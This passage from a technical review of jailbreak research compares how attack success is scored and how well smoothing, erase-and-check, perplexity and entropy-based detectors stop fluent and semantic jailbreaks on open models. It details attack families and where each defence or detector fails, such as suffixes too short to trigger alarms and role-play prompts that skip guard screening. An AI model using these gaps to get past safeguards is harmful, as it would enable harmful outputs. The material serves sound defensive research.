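| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| Harmful example dialogues | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| Average | 68.3% | 26.8% |

For translation, the researchers checked 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English. For fluent attacks, the size of the distortion varies widely. Persuasion ranks seventh of the eight attacks under keyword scoring but first under the Qwen3 judge. The judge's figures are also uncertain, because nobody had checked this version against human labels and the same model had helped write the persuasion prompts.

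Repeated attempts make the distortion worse, because a request counts as a success if any one answer passes. The researchers asked Llama-2-7B each harmful request 100 times with no jailbreak. The success rate was 100 per cent by keyword scoring, 50 per cent by the Qwen3 judge and about 42 per cent by an informal manual check.

Some researchers still use keyword scoring because it is free and instant. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scores about 215,000 answers mainly by checking them against a list of 30 refusal phrases, and also reports results from a language-model judge. *RefusalBench* (2026) checks for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of answers to biology prompts. Keyword scoring is more suitable there because the benchmark is meant to measure refusal.

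Most recent work relies on trained classifiers or language-model judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. JADES, which splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer covers each, was the most accurate. On a set of 400 answers, it agreed with the human labels 92.3 per cent of the time, followed by StrongREJECT at 89.5 per cent and HarmBench, a trained classifier, at 88.3 per cent. This dataset comes from the same earlier work as JADES, which could favour JADES, but JADES also came first on another group's dataset.

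None of the 330 answers in that other dataset is an explicit refusal, but human annotators counted only 73 as successful jailbreaks. A scorer that treated every non-refusal as a success would report a success rate of 100 per cent instead of 22 per cent. JADES wrongly counted 3.9 per cent of the failed attempts in that dataset as successes, and 5.8 per cent in the set of 400. At the higher rate, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed on about 6 per cent of requests with one attempt each, and on about 26 per cent with five attempts each if the judge's errors were independent.

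## Does altering or rewriting the prompt break a fluent attack?

Altering or rewriting the prompt breaks some fluent attacks, but much less reliably than it breaks garbled suffixes. On older models, several of these defences cut the success rate of PAIR and AutoDAN attacks by roughly half or more, but often made answers to harmless requests worse. An August 2026 audit of newer models, using publicly circulating jailbreaks, found no consistent benefit from them.

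### Random character changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that garbled suffixes are fragile. GCG prompts succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2, but changing a tenth of the characters in the suffix could push both rates below 1 per cent. SmoothLLM turns this into a defence:

1. It makes several copies of the prompt.
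2. It changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random.
3. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. It returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

With swapped characters and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1 per cent on both models.

If α is the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the chance that a vote over *N* copies stops the attack is

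P(stopped) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives a 99.4 per cent chance of stopping the attack, while an α of 0.2 gives only 3.3 per cent. Voting therefore favours the model's more common response, so if the model complies with most of the copies, the vote overrides the occasional refusal.

SmoothLLM's theoretical guarantee assumes that an attack fails whenever at least *k* characters of its suffix change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds exactly. For GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with *k* characters swapped, they fitted the curve

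success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

The fitted rate starts at about 30 per cent, reaches 5 per cent after five or six changes and never drops below 1.3 per cent, so the assumption is slightly wrong for GCG. For PAIR's readable prompts, success generally fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher rate. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute this to the meaning surviving the errors. Changing 10 per cent of characters puts an error in about two out of five five-letter words, and a model can often still understand the text.

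SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success in the original tests, by half on Vicuna and GPT-4 and by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. But it has to call the model once for each altered copy of the prompt, and it makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of the characters changed in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent.

### Deleting the end of the prompt

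*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes Erase-and-Check, a defence that assumes an attacker has added text to a harmful request that a filter would otherwise recognise. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. If the filter flags any version, the defence blocks the prompt.

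This gives a guarantee. For any set of harmful prompts *P* and any suffix *S* of at most *d* tokens,

share of prompts *P* + *S* that Erase-and-Check flags ≥ share of prompts *P* that the filter flags

If the suffix has 15 tokens and *d* is 20, one of the shortened versions is exactly *P*, and the defence blocks the prompt if the filter flags *P*. The guaranteed detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, and can be measured without running an attack. This rate was 92 per cent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 per cent with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task. With up to 20 tokens deleted, the Llama 2 version passed at least 97 per cent of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version at least 98 per cent. Without the deletions, a 12-token suffix optimised against the DistilBERT filter cut its detection rate to zero.

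The guarantee covers any suffix that is short enough, whether it is fluent or garbled.

A semantic jailbreak has no suffix whose removal would leave a plain harmful request. Deleting words from the end of "write a chapter of a novel about a family with a lemonade stall" only leaves a shorter request for a novel. Erase-and-Check's guarantee is still true, but here it can apply only to an empty suffix, which means only that the method flags the prompt at least as often as the filter does alone. The 92 and 100 per cent figures don't apply to these prompts either, because they measure how well the filters recognise blunt requests.

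Kumar and colleagues also designed versions of the defence that delete text from the middle of the prompt or remove scattered tokens. These also work only if a recognisable request remains, and they have to check many more shortened prompts. With up to six scattered tokens removed, the DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt on a data-centre GPU.

Erase-and-Check can catch a semantic jailbreak if the filter happens to flag one of the fragments, but each fragment checked adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt with an independent probability of 1 per cent, checking 21 versions would block 19 per cent of harmless prompts.

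### Masking words and rewriting the prompt

Damaging the text makes it harder for the model to understand, so two later defences try to repair or preserve the wording.

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) propose Self-Denoised Smoothing in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*. The method hides random words in several copies of the prompt and asks the model to fill the gaps. The model then answers each completed copy, and a vote over the answers decides the result. This relies on the assumption that filling the gaps removes what makes the attack work but keeps the meaning of an ordinary request.

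The researchers tested it on Vicuna-13B with 50 harmful requests, using prompts that had already broken the undefended model. With 30 per cent of the words hidden, the model recognised and refused all the GCG prompts and 86 per cent of the PAIR prompts. When PAIR attacked the defended model directly, the model refused 68 per cent, compared with 28 per cent without the defence. These figures exclude replies in which the model failed to understand the question, which happened with 76 per cent of the GCG prompts under SmoothLLM at the same 30 per cent level. The researchers' method also has mathematical guarantees, but they cover classifying a text's sentiment or topic, not jailbreaks.

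Semantic Smoothing rewrites each copy of the prompt instead of damaging it (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*). The model corrects the spelling, changes the verb tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarises, paraphrases or reformats each copy before answering it. The assumption is that a rewrite can keep the user's meaning and still break the attack. A small trained network can choose the type of rewrite for each prompt.

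A rewrite can keep the meaning of a semantic jailbreak and still break the attack if it drops the framing and keeps the request. A summary of the novel prompt might be "give a lemonade recipe", which the model would refuse. In the tests, summarising was the most effective single type of rewrite against PAIR, and the trained network tended to choose it for attacks. Karne found that models refuse blunt requests far more often than indirect ones, which also suggests that a blunt summary could help. But a paraphrase that softens the request could make the attack stronger.

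With a trained network choosing the rewrites, Semantic Smoothing made attacks aimed directly at the defended Vicuna-13B less successful. PAIR's success rate fell from 76 to 34 per cent, and AutoDAN's from 90 to 42 per cent. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues reused prompts written for the undefended model, and PAIR's success rate fell from 100 to 20 per cent. The first test is better evidence, since a prompt chosen because it worked once may fail on a second attempt even without a defence.

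### A 2026 retest on readable attacks

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, compared several of these defences with their own method, which damages each copy, rewrites it and then takes a vote. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines different jailbreak strategies. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, the newest of their four models, show the cost of each defence as well as its benefit:

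| Defence | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Accuracy on harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 32% | 60% | 61.0% |
| Erase-and-Check | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Semantic Smoothing, random rewrites | 26% | 52% | 42.5% |
| Semantic Smoothing, trained choice | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Lin and colleagues' method, trained choice | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

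Erase-and-Check stopped the most attacks, even though its guarantee does not cover prompts like these. However, it nearly halved the model's accuracy on harmless instructions. SmoothLLM reduced accuracy even more and stopped far fewer attacks. Semantic Smoothing, when trained to choose among rewrites, balanced blocking attacks and preserving accuracy better, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against it almost half the time.

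Without a defence, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna-7B 98 per cent of the time. SmoothLLM reduced this to 52 per cent, and Semantic Smoothing with the trained choice reduced it to 22 per cent. When Lin and colleagues ran PAIR against each defended model, the rates rose only to 60 and 28 per cent.

The word "guaranteed" in their title depends on a condition. To stop an attack with probability 1 − ε, each altered copy must draw a refusal with probability

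α ≥ 1/2 + √(log(1/ε) ÷ 2*N*)

For a 95 per cent guarantee with ten copies, α must be at least 0.89, so the model must already refuse about nine in ten altered copies. It is uncertain whether it does so for a fluent attack.

### The August 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues tested all four defences and a perplexity filter on semantic jailbreaks. They gathered 100 single-message prompts from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub, Discord and research datasets, and added some of their own. The prompts used role-play, assigned personas, hypothetical scenarios, paraphrases and altered instructions. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, on a local workstation with no outside moderation.

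Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and the pattern they expected if semantic jailbreaks violated it. They predicted that attacks would succeed at least as often against SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing as against the undefended model, and that the success rate against Erase-and-Check would stay the same however much text it deleted. They expected the model to rebuild the attack as it filled the gaps in Self-Denoised Smoothing, and the perplexity filter to raise almost no alarms.

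The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
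| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

No defence changed the mean attack success rate by more than 2.67 percentage points, and none of the changes is distinguishable from chance by the audit's significance test. But the means are a poor guide to how well the defences work, because four of the models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite can show a benefit. The attack's combined success rate against these two was 40 per cent without a defence, 43.5 per cent with SmoothLLM, 31.5 per cent with Erase-and-Check, 32 per cent with Self-Denoised Smoothing and 47 per cent with Semantic Smoothing.

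The audit is smaller than its total of 13,800 records suggests. About 6,000 records come from a separate test of attacks spread over several messages, where many more attacks succeeded. Most of the rest repeat the same 100 prompts under different settings.

### Can a defence make a model less safe?

Pratap and colleagues stress that defences sometimes helped the attacker. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. The largest increase was for Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised the number of successful attacks from 24 to 38 out of 100 (p ≈ 0.03). They suggest that the random errors SmoothLLM adds disturb the surface wording that Phi-4 learned to refuse but leave the role-play intact. If so, adding more errors should raise the success rate further, but they did not test this.

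The evidence for a harmful effect is weak. The analysis did not correct for making 30 comparisons, and the simplest correction would require a p-value below about 0.0017. It also treats the two sets of 100 results as unrelated, although both come from the same prompts.

Voting might also explain the increase. The undefended model answered each prompt once, whereas SmoothLLM took the majority of ten answers. A prompt that succeeds in 70 per cent of single attempts wins a ten-copy vote about 85 per cent of the time, even if the character changes have no effect. Running the vote on ten unaltered copies would have separated the two explanations.

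Five of the 11 increases are harder to explain because they occurred under Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter. As published, both can only block prompts, so they can't make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. Yet DeepSeek went from 0 to 11 per cent under Erase-and-Check, which is too large an increase to be chance. Either the models' answers or the judge's labels must have differed between runs, or the audit's version of Erase-and-Check did more than block prompts.

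Another Erase-and-Check result points to the second possibility. The audit deleted the last 10, 30 or 50 per cent of each prompt, up to about 198 tokens on average, and the success rate was 13.16 per cent every time. Each prompt's shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe. This matches the prediction and suggests that the attacks had no removable ending. But the audit counts 91 successful jailbreaks as missed among the 283 records in which every version was unsafe. The published rule blocks a prompt if any version is flagged, so the defence should have blocked all 283. "Unsafe" may refer to the model's answers to the shortened prompts rather than the filter's verdicts, in which case the audit did not test Erase-and-Check as Kumar and colleagues designed it.

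The best-supported change in the table is the improvement with Self-Denoised Smoothing, which cut Granite's rate from 56 to 28 per cent (p < 0.001). This would remain significant after correction for 30 comparisons. The test assumes 100 completed runs, and 43 of the 600 runs with this defence ended in errors, but the drop is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

Pratap and colleagues argue that the defence only added noise, citing the rise in Phi-4's rate from 24 to 36 per cent. That increase is not statistically significant, so it does little to offset the improvement on Granite. Their prediction was also loose enough to fit both results. Something in the process evidently weakened many of the attacks on Granite, even though a model could plausibly rebuild a long role-play from the 70 per cent of words left visible.

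### A perplexity filter that never raised an alarm

The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records cover 600 combinations of prompt and model, each scored at five thresholds, so they are not 3,000 separate tests.

The audit's filter also differs from the one that Alon and Kamfonas published, which compares a prompt's perplexity with a threshold near 1,000. The audit's is described as a "token-ratio detector" with a 10-token window and thresholds from 2 to 10. These thresholds are presumably ratios, because a filter that blocked any text with a perplexity above 2 would block nearly everything. The audit did not test this filter on garbled prompts, so it does not show that the filter would flag any attack at all.

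The mean success rate still fell from 13.33 to 11.53 per cent, which a detector that never fired cannot have caused. Phi-4's rate fell from 24 to 11 per cent. If this is treated as 11 successes out of 100, the audit's own test would give a p-value of about 0.016, which is stronger than the evidence that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe. The audit also reports that a token-ratio rule filtered 803 more records, although no score exceeded the threshold, but it is unclear what happened to them. If the rule blocked those prompts, that could explain Phi-4's drop but not Gemma's rise from 0 to 5 per cent.

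Differences between runs may therefore be as large as most of the effects attributed to the defences. Repeating the undefended test several times would have shown how much the rates vary from run to run.

Perplexity filters probably do still miss these prompts, because other studies found the same with more standard filters. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a perplexity filter reduced GCG's success to zero on all three models where they tried it, but left AutoDAN-Turbo's success unchanged on all four.

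### Who judged the answers?

The audit used Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, to label which answers were jailbreaks, and three people checked some of its labels. A guard model can miss harmful content in fiction or role-play, so the true success rates may be higher, including for the four models that scored zero. If it made the same errors in every condition, they would distort the absolute rates more than the comparisons between defences.

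None of the prompts was tuned to get past a particular defence, so Granite's improvement under Self-Denoised Smoothing might not last once attackers knew about that defence.

### Why did the defences do better in earlier tests?

The earlier tests mostly used older models (Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5) and attacks that a program had written for the model under test. Such an attack may depend on its exact wording, even if it reads naturally, so rewording may stop it from working. A role-play prompt shared online has probably worked in many versions and on many models, so it may be less sensitive to rewording. The audit's prompts were also long, so a few changes leave much of the framing in place.

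The audit may also have tested a weaker version of Semantic Smoothing, because its configuration lists seven rewritten copies but no trained network to choose the rewrites. In tests by Ji and colleagues, 58 per cent of PAIR's direct attacks on Vicuna succeeded when the rewrites were chosen at random, compared with 34 per cent when the network chose them. The network was trained on PAIR and GCG prompts, however, so it might work less well on public role-plays.

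Granite would be a good model for settling the disagreement because it is recent and complied with more than half of the audit's prompts. Running PAIR and the public prompts on it with the same version of Semantic Smoothing would show whether the attack type or the model explains the difference.

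## Can token-by-token uncertainty reveal a fluent suffix?

Token-by-token uncertainty can often reveal a fluent suffix. The suffix can leave a prompt's average perplexity looking normal but still keep the model a little more uncertain than usual over a long run of tokens. A detector that adds up these small differences caught most suffixes in a 2026 test, though it also flagged about a fifth of the harmless prompts. It can't catch semantic jailbreaks, because they have no suffix. Two other detectors measure uncertainty at the start of the model's answer, and one did well on semantic jailbreaks, but mostly on models from 2023.

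### Next-token entropy

Perplexity depends on the probability of each token that actually appears. **Next-token entropy** measures how uncertain the model is before the token appears, using the probabilities of all the tokens in its vocabulary:

entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

If the model gives four tokens a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Entropy doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

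Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that attacks might raise entropy because a fluent suffix needs words that both read naturally and affect the model, and more such words are available where many continuations are plausible. In their data, harmful requests alone had about the same entropy as the system prompt, but the suffixes often raised it and kept it high.

### How CPD Online works

Alshaalan and Rodrigues presented their detector, CPD Online, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. CPD stands for change-point detection, the statistical problem of finding where a series of measurements shifts to a new level. The detector works in four steps:

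1. It records the entropy at each token of the system prompt and takes the median as the normal level. It then finds each value's distance from that level, takes the median of those distances (the *median absolute deviation*) and multiplies it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation. This is the normal spread.
2. For each token of the user's message, it calculates a standardised score, *Z* = (entropy − normal level) ÷ normal spread.
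3. It keeps a running sum, *W* = max(0, previous *W* + *Z* − *k*), which starts at zero. A larger *k* makes the sum grow more slowly.
4. It raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *h*.

Suppose a very short system prompt has entropies of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7. The median is 2, the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 5, and their median is 1, so the normal spread is 1.48. A user token with an entropy of 4 gets a *Z* of 1.35. Changing the outlying 7 to 70 would not change this result, which is why the detector uses medians instead of averages.

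Suppose *h* is 5 and *k* is 0. A single spike of 3 raises the sum to 3, and if the next tokens score −0.5 each, the sum is back at zero six tokens later. A steady 0.8 per token raises the sum to 5.6 at the seventh token, where it first exceeds *h* and triggers an alarm.

Real thresholds are higher, such as the 43.9 that the poster by Alshaalan and Rodrigues uses for Llama-2-7B. Starting from zero, a suffix that adds 0.8 per token would need 55 tokens to reach that threshold, and a 20-token suffix would need to average about 2.2 per token. A short suffix that raises entropy only slightly could therefore end before the sum triggers an alarm. On the poster's charts, the sum rises abruptly for GCG's garbled suffixes and more gradually for the fluent ones.

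The detector adds little computation because the chat model already calculates these probabilities as it processes the prompt. It also estimates the start of the suffix as the token after the sum was last at zero.

### The perplexity-matched test

The test used 1,012 harmless prompts and 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five families of attack: 200 from GCG, 200 from AutoDAN, 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST and 200 from AutoDAN-HGA. AdvPrompter trains a small language model to write the suffixes. Half of the harmless prompts came from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a set of varied instructions.

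Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the harmless prompts on perplexity to those from AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST, so whole-prompt perplexity was bound to score near chance. Windowed perplexity is a more informative baseline. They tried five window sizes for it and reported the one with the best F1 for each model.

| Model | F1, windowed perplexity | F1, CPD Online | AUROC, windowed perplexity | AUROC, CPD Online |
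|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Half the prompts are attacks, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67. Relative to that baseline, the gain on Llama-2-7B is large, but on Vicuna-7B the two detectors differ by only 0.001 in F1 and windowed perplexity has the higher AUROC.

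The results also varied between subsets of the data. Alshaalan and Rodrigues split the prompts into five parts and tested on each part in turn, with the threshold set on the other four. On four of the six models, the standard deviation of CPD Online's F1 across the five tests was larger than its advantage. CPD Online's F1 was at least as high on every model, but all six models processed the same attacks, so the six results are not independent.

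An appendix reports a harder test, in which the threshold was set without using the family of attacks it was tested on. CPD Online lost its advantage, with an average F1 of 0.47 across the six models and five families, against 0.48 for windowed perplexity. Both scores are low partly because each round had only 100 to 312 attacks against the harmless prompts, and F1 falls when attacks are rarer. The comparison favoured windowed perplexity, because its window size was chosen in hindsight as the best for each round. Even so, a defender can't count on the gains in the table when facing a new kind of suffix.

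CPD Online located the suffix better than windowed perplexity did. On Llama-2-7B, 79.6 per cent of the prompts it flagged were attacks where the alarm came only inside the suffix, compared with 17 to 46 per cent for windowed perplexity. The other 20.4 per cent were harmless prompts, so it raised no alarms outside the suffix on any attack it flagged. The short requests probably helped, because the sum has few tokens in which to reach a threshold in the forties before the suffix begins.

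These shares and the F1 of 0.82 imply that CPD Online caught about 84 per cent of the attacks and flagged about 22 per cent of the harmless prompts. Ordinary traffic should be easier to classify than prompts chosen to resemble attacks, but a detector with a false-positive rate near this could not be used on its own to block prompts.

### Adding up matters more than entropy

The title of the ICML paper puts entropy first, but its own comparison suggests that the running sum does most of the work. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried the sum with *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually appeared. Log-loss is what perplexity averages. They also tried both measures without the sum, scoring each prompt by its highest single token. The F1 scores on Llama-2-7B were:

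| | Log-loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

The running sum raises F1 by 0.14 with log-loss and 0.12 with entropy, and log-loss does better than entropy with or without it. So the token probabilities that perplexity filters use still contain evidence of a fluent suffix, but averaging them over the whole prompt hides it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it but, they say, not for log-loss.

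A sum can also grow larger in a longer prompt, which could account for some of the gain. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the harmless prompts to the attacks on perplexity but not on length, and a suffix makes a prompt longer. The result of setting *k* to −0.5 fits this explanation. That setting adds half a point at every token even when entropy is exactly normal, so the score depends more on length, and it raised F1 on all six models, to between 0.81 and 0.86.

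In the separate Llama-2-7B test, CPD Online improved as the harmless prompts became less predictable, while windowed perplexity got much worse. CPD Online's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and its false-positive rate fell from 29 to 18 per cent. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute this to harmless prompts having stable entropy even when it is high. However, Alon and Kamfonas found that harmless prompts with very high perplexity are often short. A short prompt gives the sum little time to build up. Scoring the same prompts by length alone would show how much of the signal comes from length.

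### Screening prompts for a guard model

CPD Online is more practical as a first stage that decides which prompts a guard model examines. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it in this role with the first two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, on the same 17,297 prompts they used to test perplexity in that role. Each guard call took about half a second on a data-centre GPU.

They give two savings figures for each guard. The lower one is for the threshold with the best F1, and the higher one is for the threshold that skips the most calls while keeping the same F1 to two decimal places.

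| Guard model | Recall, guard alone | Calls saved, best F1 | Calls saved, highest savings | Recall, highest savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 85% | 22.3% | 42.2% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 67% | 16.7% | 33.8% | 65% |

With windowed perplexity as the first stage, the same rule for the highest savings gave 18.2 and 13.5 per cent.

For Llama Guard 1, the higher figure saves 7,301 calls, or about 67 minutes of GPU time out of 2 hours 39 minutes, but about 22 more of the 724 attacks go undetected. This loss doesn't show up in F1 because the guard would have wrongly flagged some of the other skipped prompts.

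Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe the traffic as realistic in their plain-language summary. The share of attacks is plausible for a large service, but the harmless prompts were unusually unpredictable, which affects CPD Online's false-positive rate. An operator would therefore need to measure the savings on its own traffic. As with perplexity screening, any semantic jailbreak that scores low skips the guard.

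### Prompts with no suffix

CPD Online depends on a change partway through the prompt, and a semantic jailbreak has no suffix to cause one. A jailbreak framed as a request for a novel chapter may have high entropy throughout because fiction is hard to predict, but so may a harmless request for fiction.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues limit their claims to optimised text at the end of a prompt, and leave attacks placed before the request or hidden in retrieved documents to future work. When Pratap and colleagues applied the same running-sum rule to whole conversations, they found no upward drift for it to detect.

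*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) measured whether entropy tends to rise or fall over the course of a prompt. This trend distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones better than average entropy, which did little to separate them. In harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall on Llama and Qwen models but rise on a Gemma model, so an alarm that responds only to rises would miss the signal on the Llama and Qwen models. The signal was also weaker at the final layer, where CPD Online measures entropy, than in the middle layers.

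The harmful prompts in that study came from standard collections, and Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any of these prompts led to a harmful answer. The trend may therefore reflect how harmful requests are usually worded and could be absent from a fluent jailbreak.

### SENTRY: the first ten tokens of the answer

A detector that measures the model's uncertainty as it answers does not need to find a suffix. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a safety-trained model is confident both when it refuses and when it answers a harmless question. They expected it to be less certain of its words when it answers a jailbreak, because such an answer resembles little in its training.

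Their detector, SENTRY, scores the first ten tokens that the model writes:

score = *w*₁ × (−log *p*₁) + … + *w*₁₀ × (−log *p*₁₀)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. The weights *w* add up to 1 and are larger for tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence more. Rubenbauer and colleagues call this a form of entropy, but the formula uses log-loss. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.58 when the first token has a weight of 0.8, but 0.22 when the second has that weight.

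The larger of two tests used 200 harmless prompts, 200 openly harmful ones and 200 attacks. SENTRY's F1 for detecting successful attacks was between 0.77 and 0.82 on four Llama models and Mistral-7B, but only 0.59 on Vicuna-13B and 0.35 on Falcon3-7B. A small version of Llama Guard 3 scored between 0.05 and 0.54 on the same answers, but it also had only ten tokens to judge, and Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that it needs much more text.

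None of these attacks was fluent. Most models received prompts with bracketed colour names and digits inserted every few words, and Llama 2 received text corrupted with a stray symbol. Both also contained instructions to adopt a persona, but the study did not test those separately. The surrounding text was the same for every request, so the results cover two attack templates. On a DeepSeek model in the smaller test, at least half of the attack answers had the same score to two decimal places, which suggests many of them opened with the same words.

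The threshold is another problem. Rubenbauer and colleagues set it at the third quartile of the scores for 50 harmless prompts, so by design it flags about a quarter of such prompts. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold was 0.21. When they scored about 2,000 prompts from another collection, the middle half of the harmless prompts' scores averaged 0.24, so SENTRY would probably have flagged around half of the harmless prompts.

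### Confidence in the first token of the answer

A simpler detector has better evidence on fluent prompts. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured the probability the model gives to its most likely first answer token. They treat a low value as a sign of a jailbreak, on the theory that the probability is split between starting to comply and starting to refuse.

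The plain version of this measure was unreliable. On Vicuna-13B, its AUROC for AutoDAN prompts (the method Alshaalan and Rodrigues call AutoDAN-HGA) was 0.05, so the model's uncertainty was nearly always lower after an attack than after a harmless prompt. A likely reason is that these prompts often dictate how the answer must begin, which makes the first word easy to predict.

Chen and colleagues put a short encouraging instruction, such as one telling the model it is a good assistant, before every prompt. This raised confidence more for harmless prompts than for attacks. They also divided the model's raw scores for the possible tokens by a constant, the *temperature*, before converting them to probabilities. This can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. For example, at a temperature of 1, raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 give a top probability of 73 per cent, and scores of 10,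 8 and 8 give 79 per cent. At a temperature of 2, the first set gives the higher figure, 62 per cent compared with 58.

They tested the resulting detector, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), on 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. The table shows the range of AUROC across the models tested for each attack:

| Attack | Perplexity | Plain first-token confidence | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|
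| AutoDAN | 0.70–0.82 | 0.05–0.89 | 0.75–0.96 |
| AdvPrompter | 0.34–0.69 | 0.33–0.90 | 0.72–0.90 |
| PAIR | 0.11–0.32 | 0.53–0.95 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Hand-written, competing objectives | 0.49–0.53 | 0.43–0.92 | 0.80–0.97 |
| GCG | 0.96–0.99 | 0.03–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |

All the attacks except GCG are readable. The PAIR prompts and many of the hand-written ones work through their framing, which makes them close to semantic jailbreaks. FJD detected them at least as well as it detected the fluent suffixes from AdvPrompter. Perplexity did far worse than chance on PAIR because those prompts were more predictable than the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues also call a second group of hand-written attacks readable, but most of these use encodings, altered spelling or unusual formats.

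At the reported thresholds, FJD caught 99 per cent of PAIR prompts on Vicuna-13B and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless prompts. On Vicuna-7B, it caught 68 per cent of AutoDAN prompts and wrongly flagged 23 per cent of harmless ones. An operator could not assume a result on one model would carry over to another.

The harmless prompts may also have made the task too easy. They came from general conversations, reasoning problems and language-comprehension tests, while the attacks all contained openly harmful requests from AdvBench. A model's token predictions may be less certain after any request that sounds dangerous, even a harmless one. Testing FJD on XSTest's safe prompts, which share vocabulary with harmful requests, would show whether it detects jailbreaks or just sensitive topics.

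FJD needs no extra run of the model. Llama 2 processed a batch of harmless prompts in 394 seconds without the detector and 396 seconds with it, compared with 1,568 seconds for SmoothLLM. But the instruction FJD adds does change the answers somewhat.

### Access, newer models and adaptive attackers

All three detectors need the model's probabilities. A company running its own model has them, but a customer using a closed model may receive only text. SENTRY and FJD need probabilities only for the answer, which some providers supply. Chen and colleagues ran FJD on GPT-3.5 using these. CPD Online needs the full distribution at every token of the prompt, which is harder for a customer to get.

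The models in these tests are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The newest model tested in CPD Online is Qwen2.5, from 2024. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning nearly always starts the same way, confidence in the first token may reveal little.

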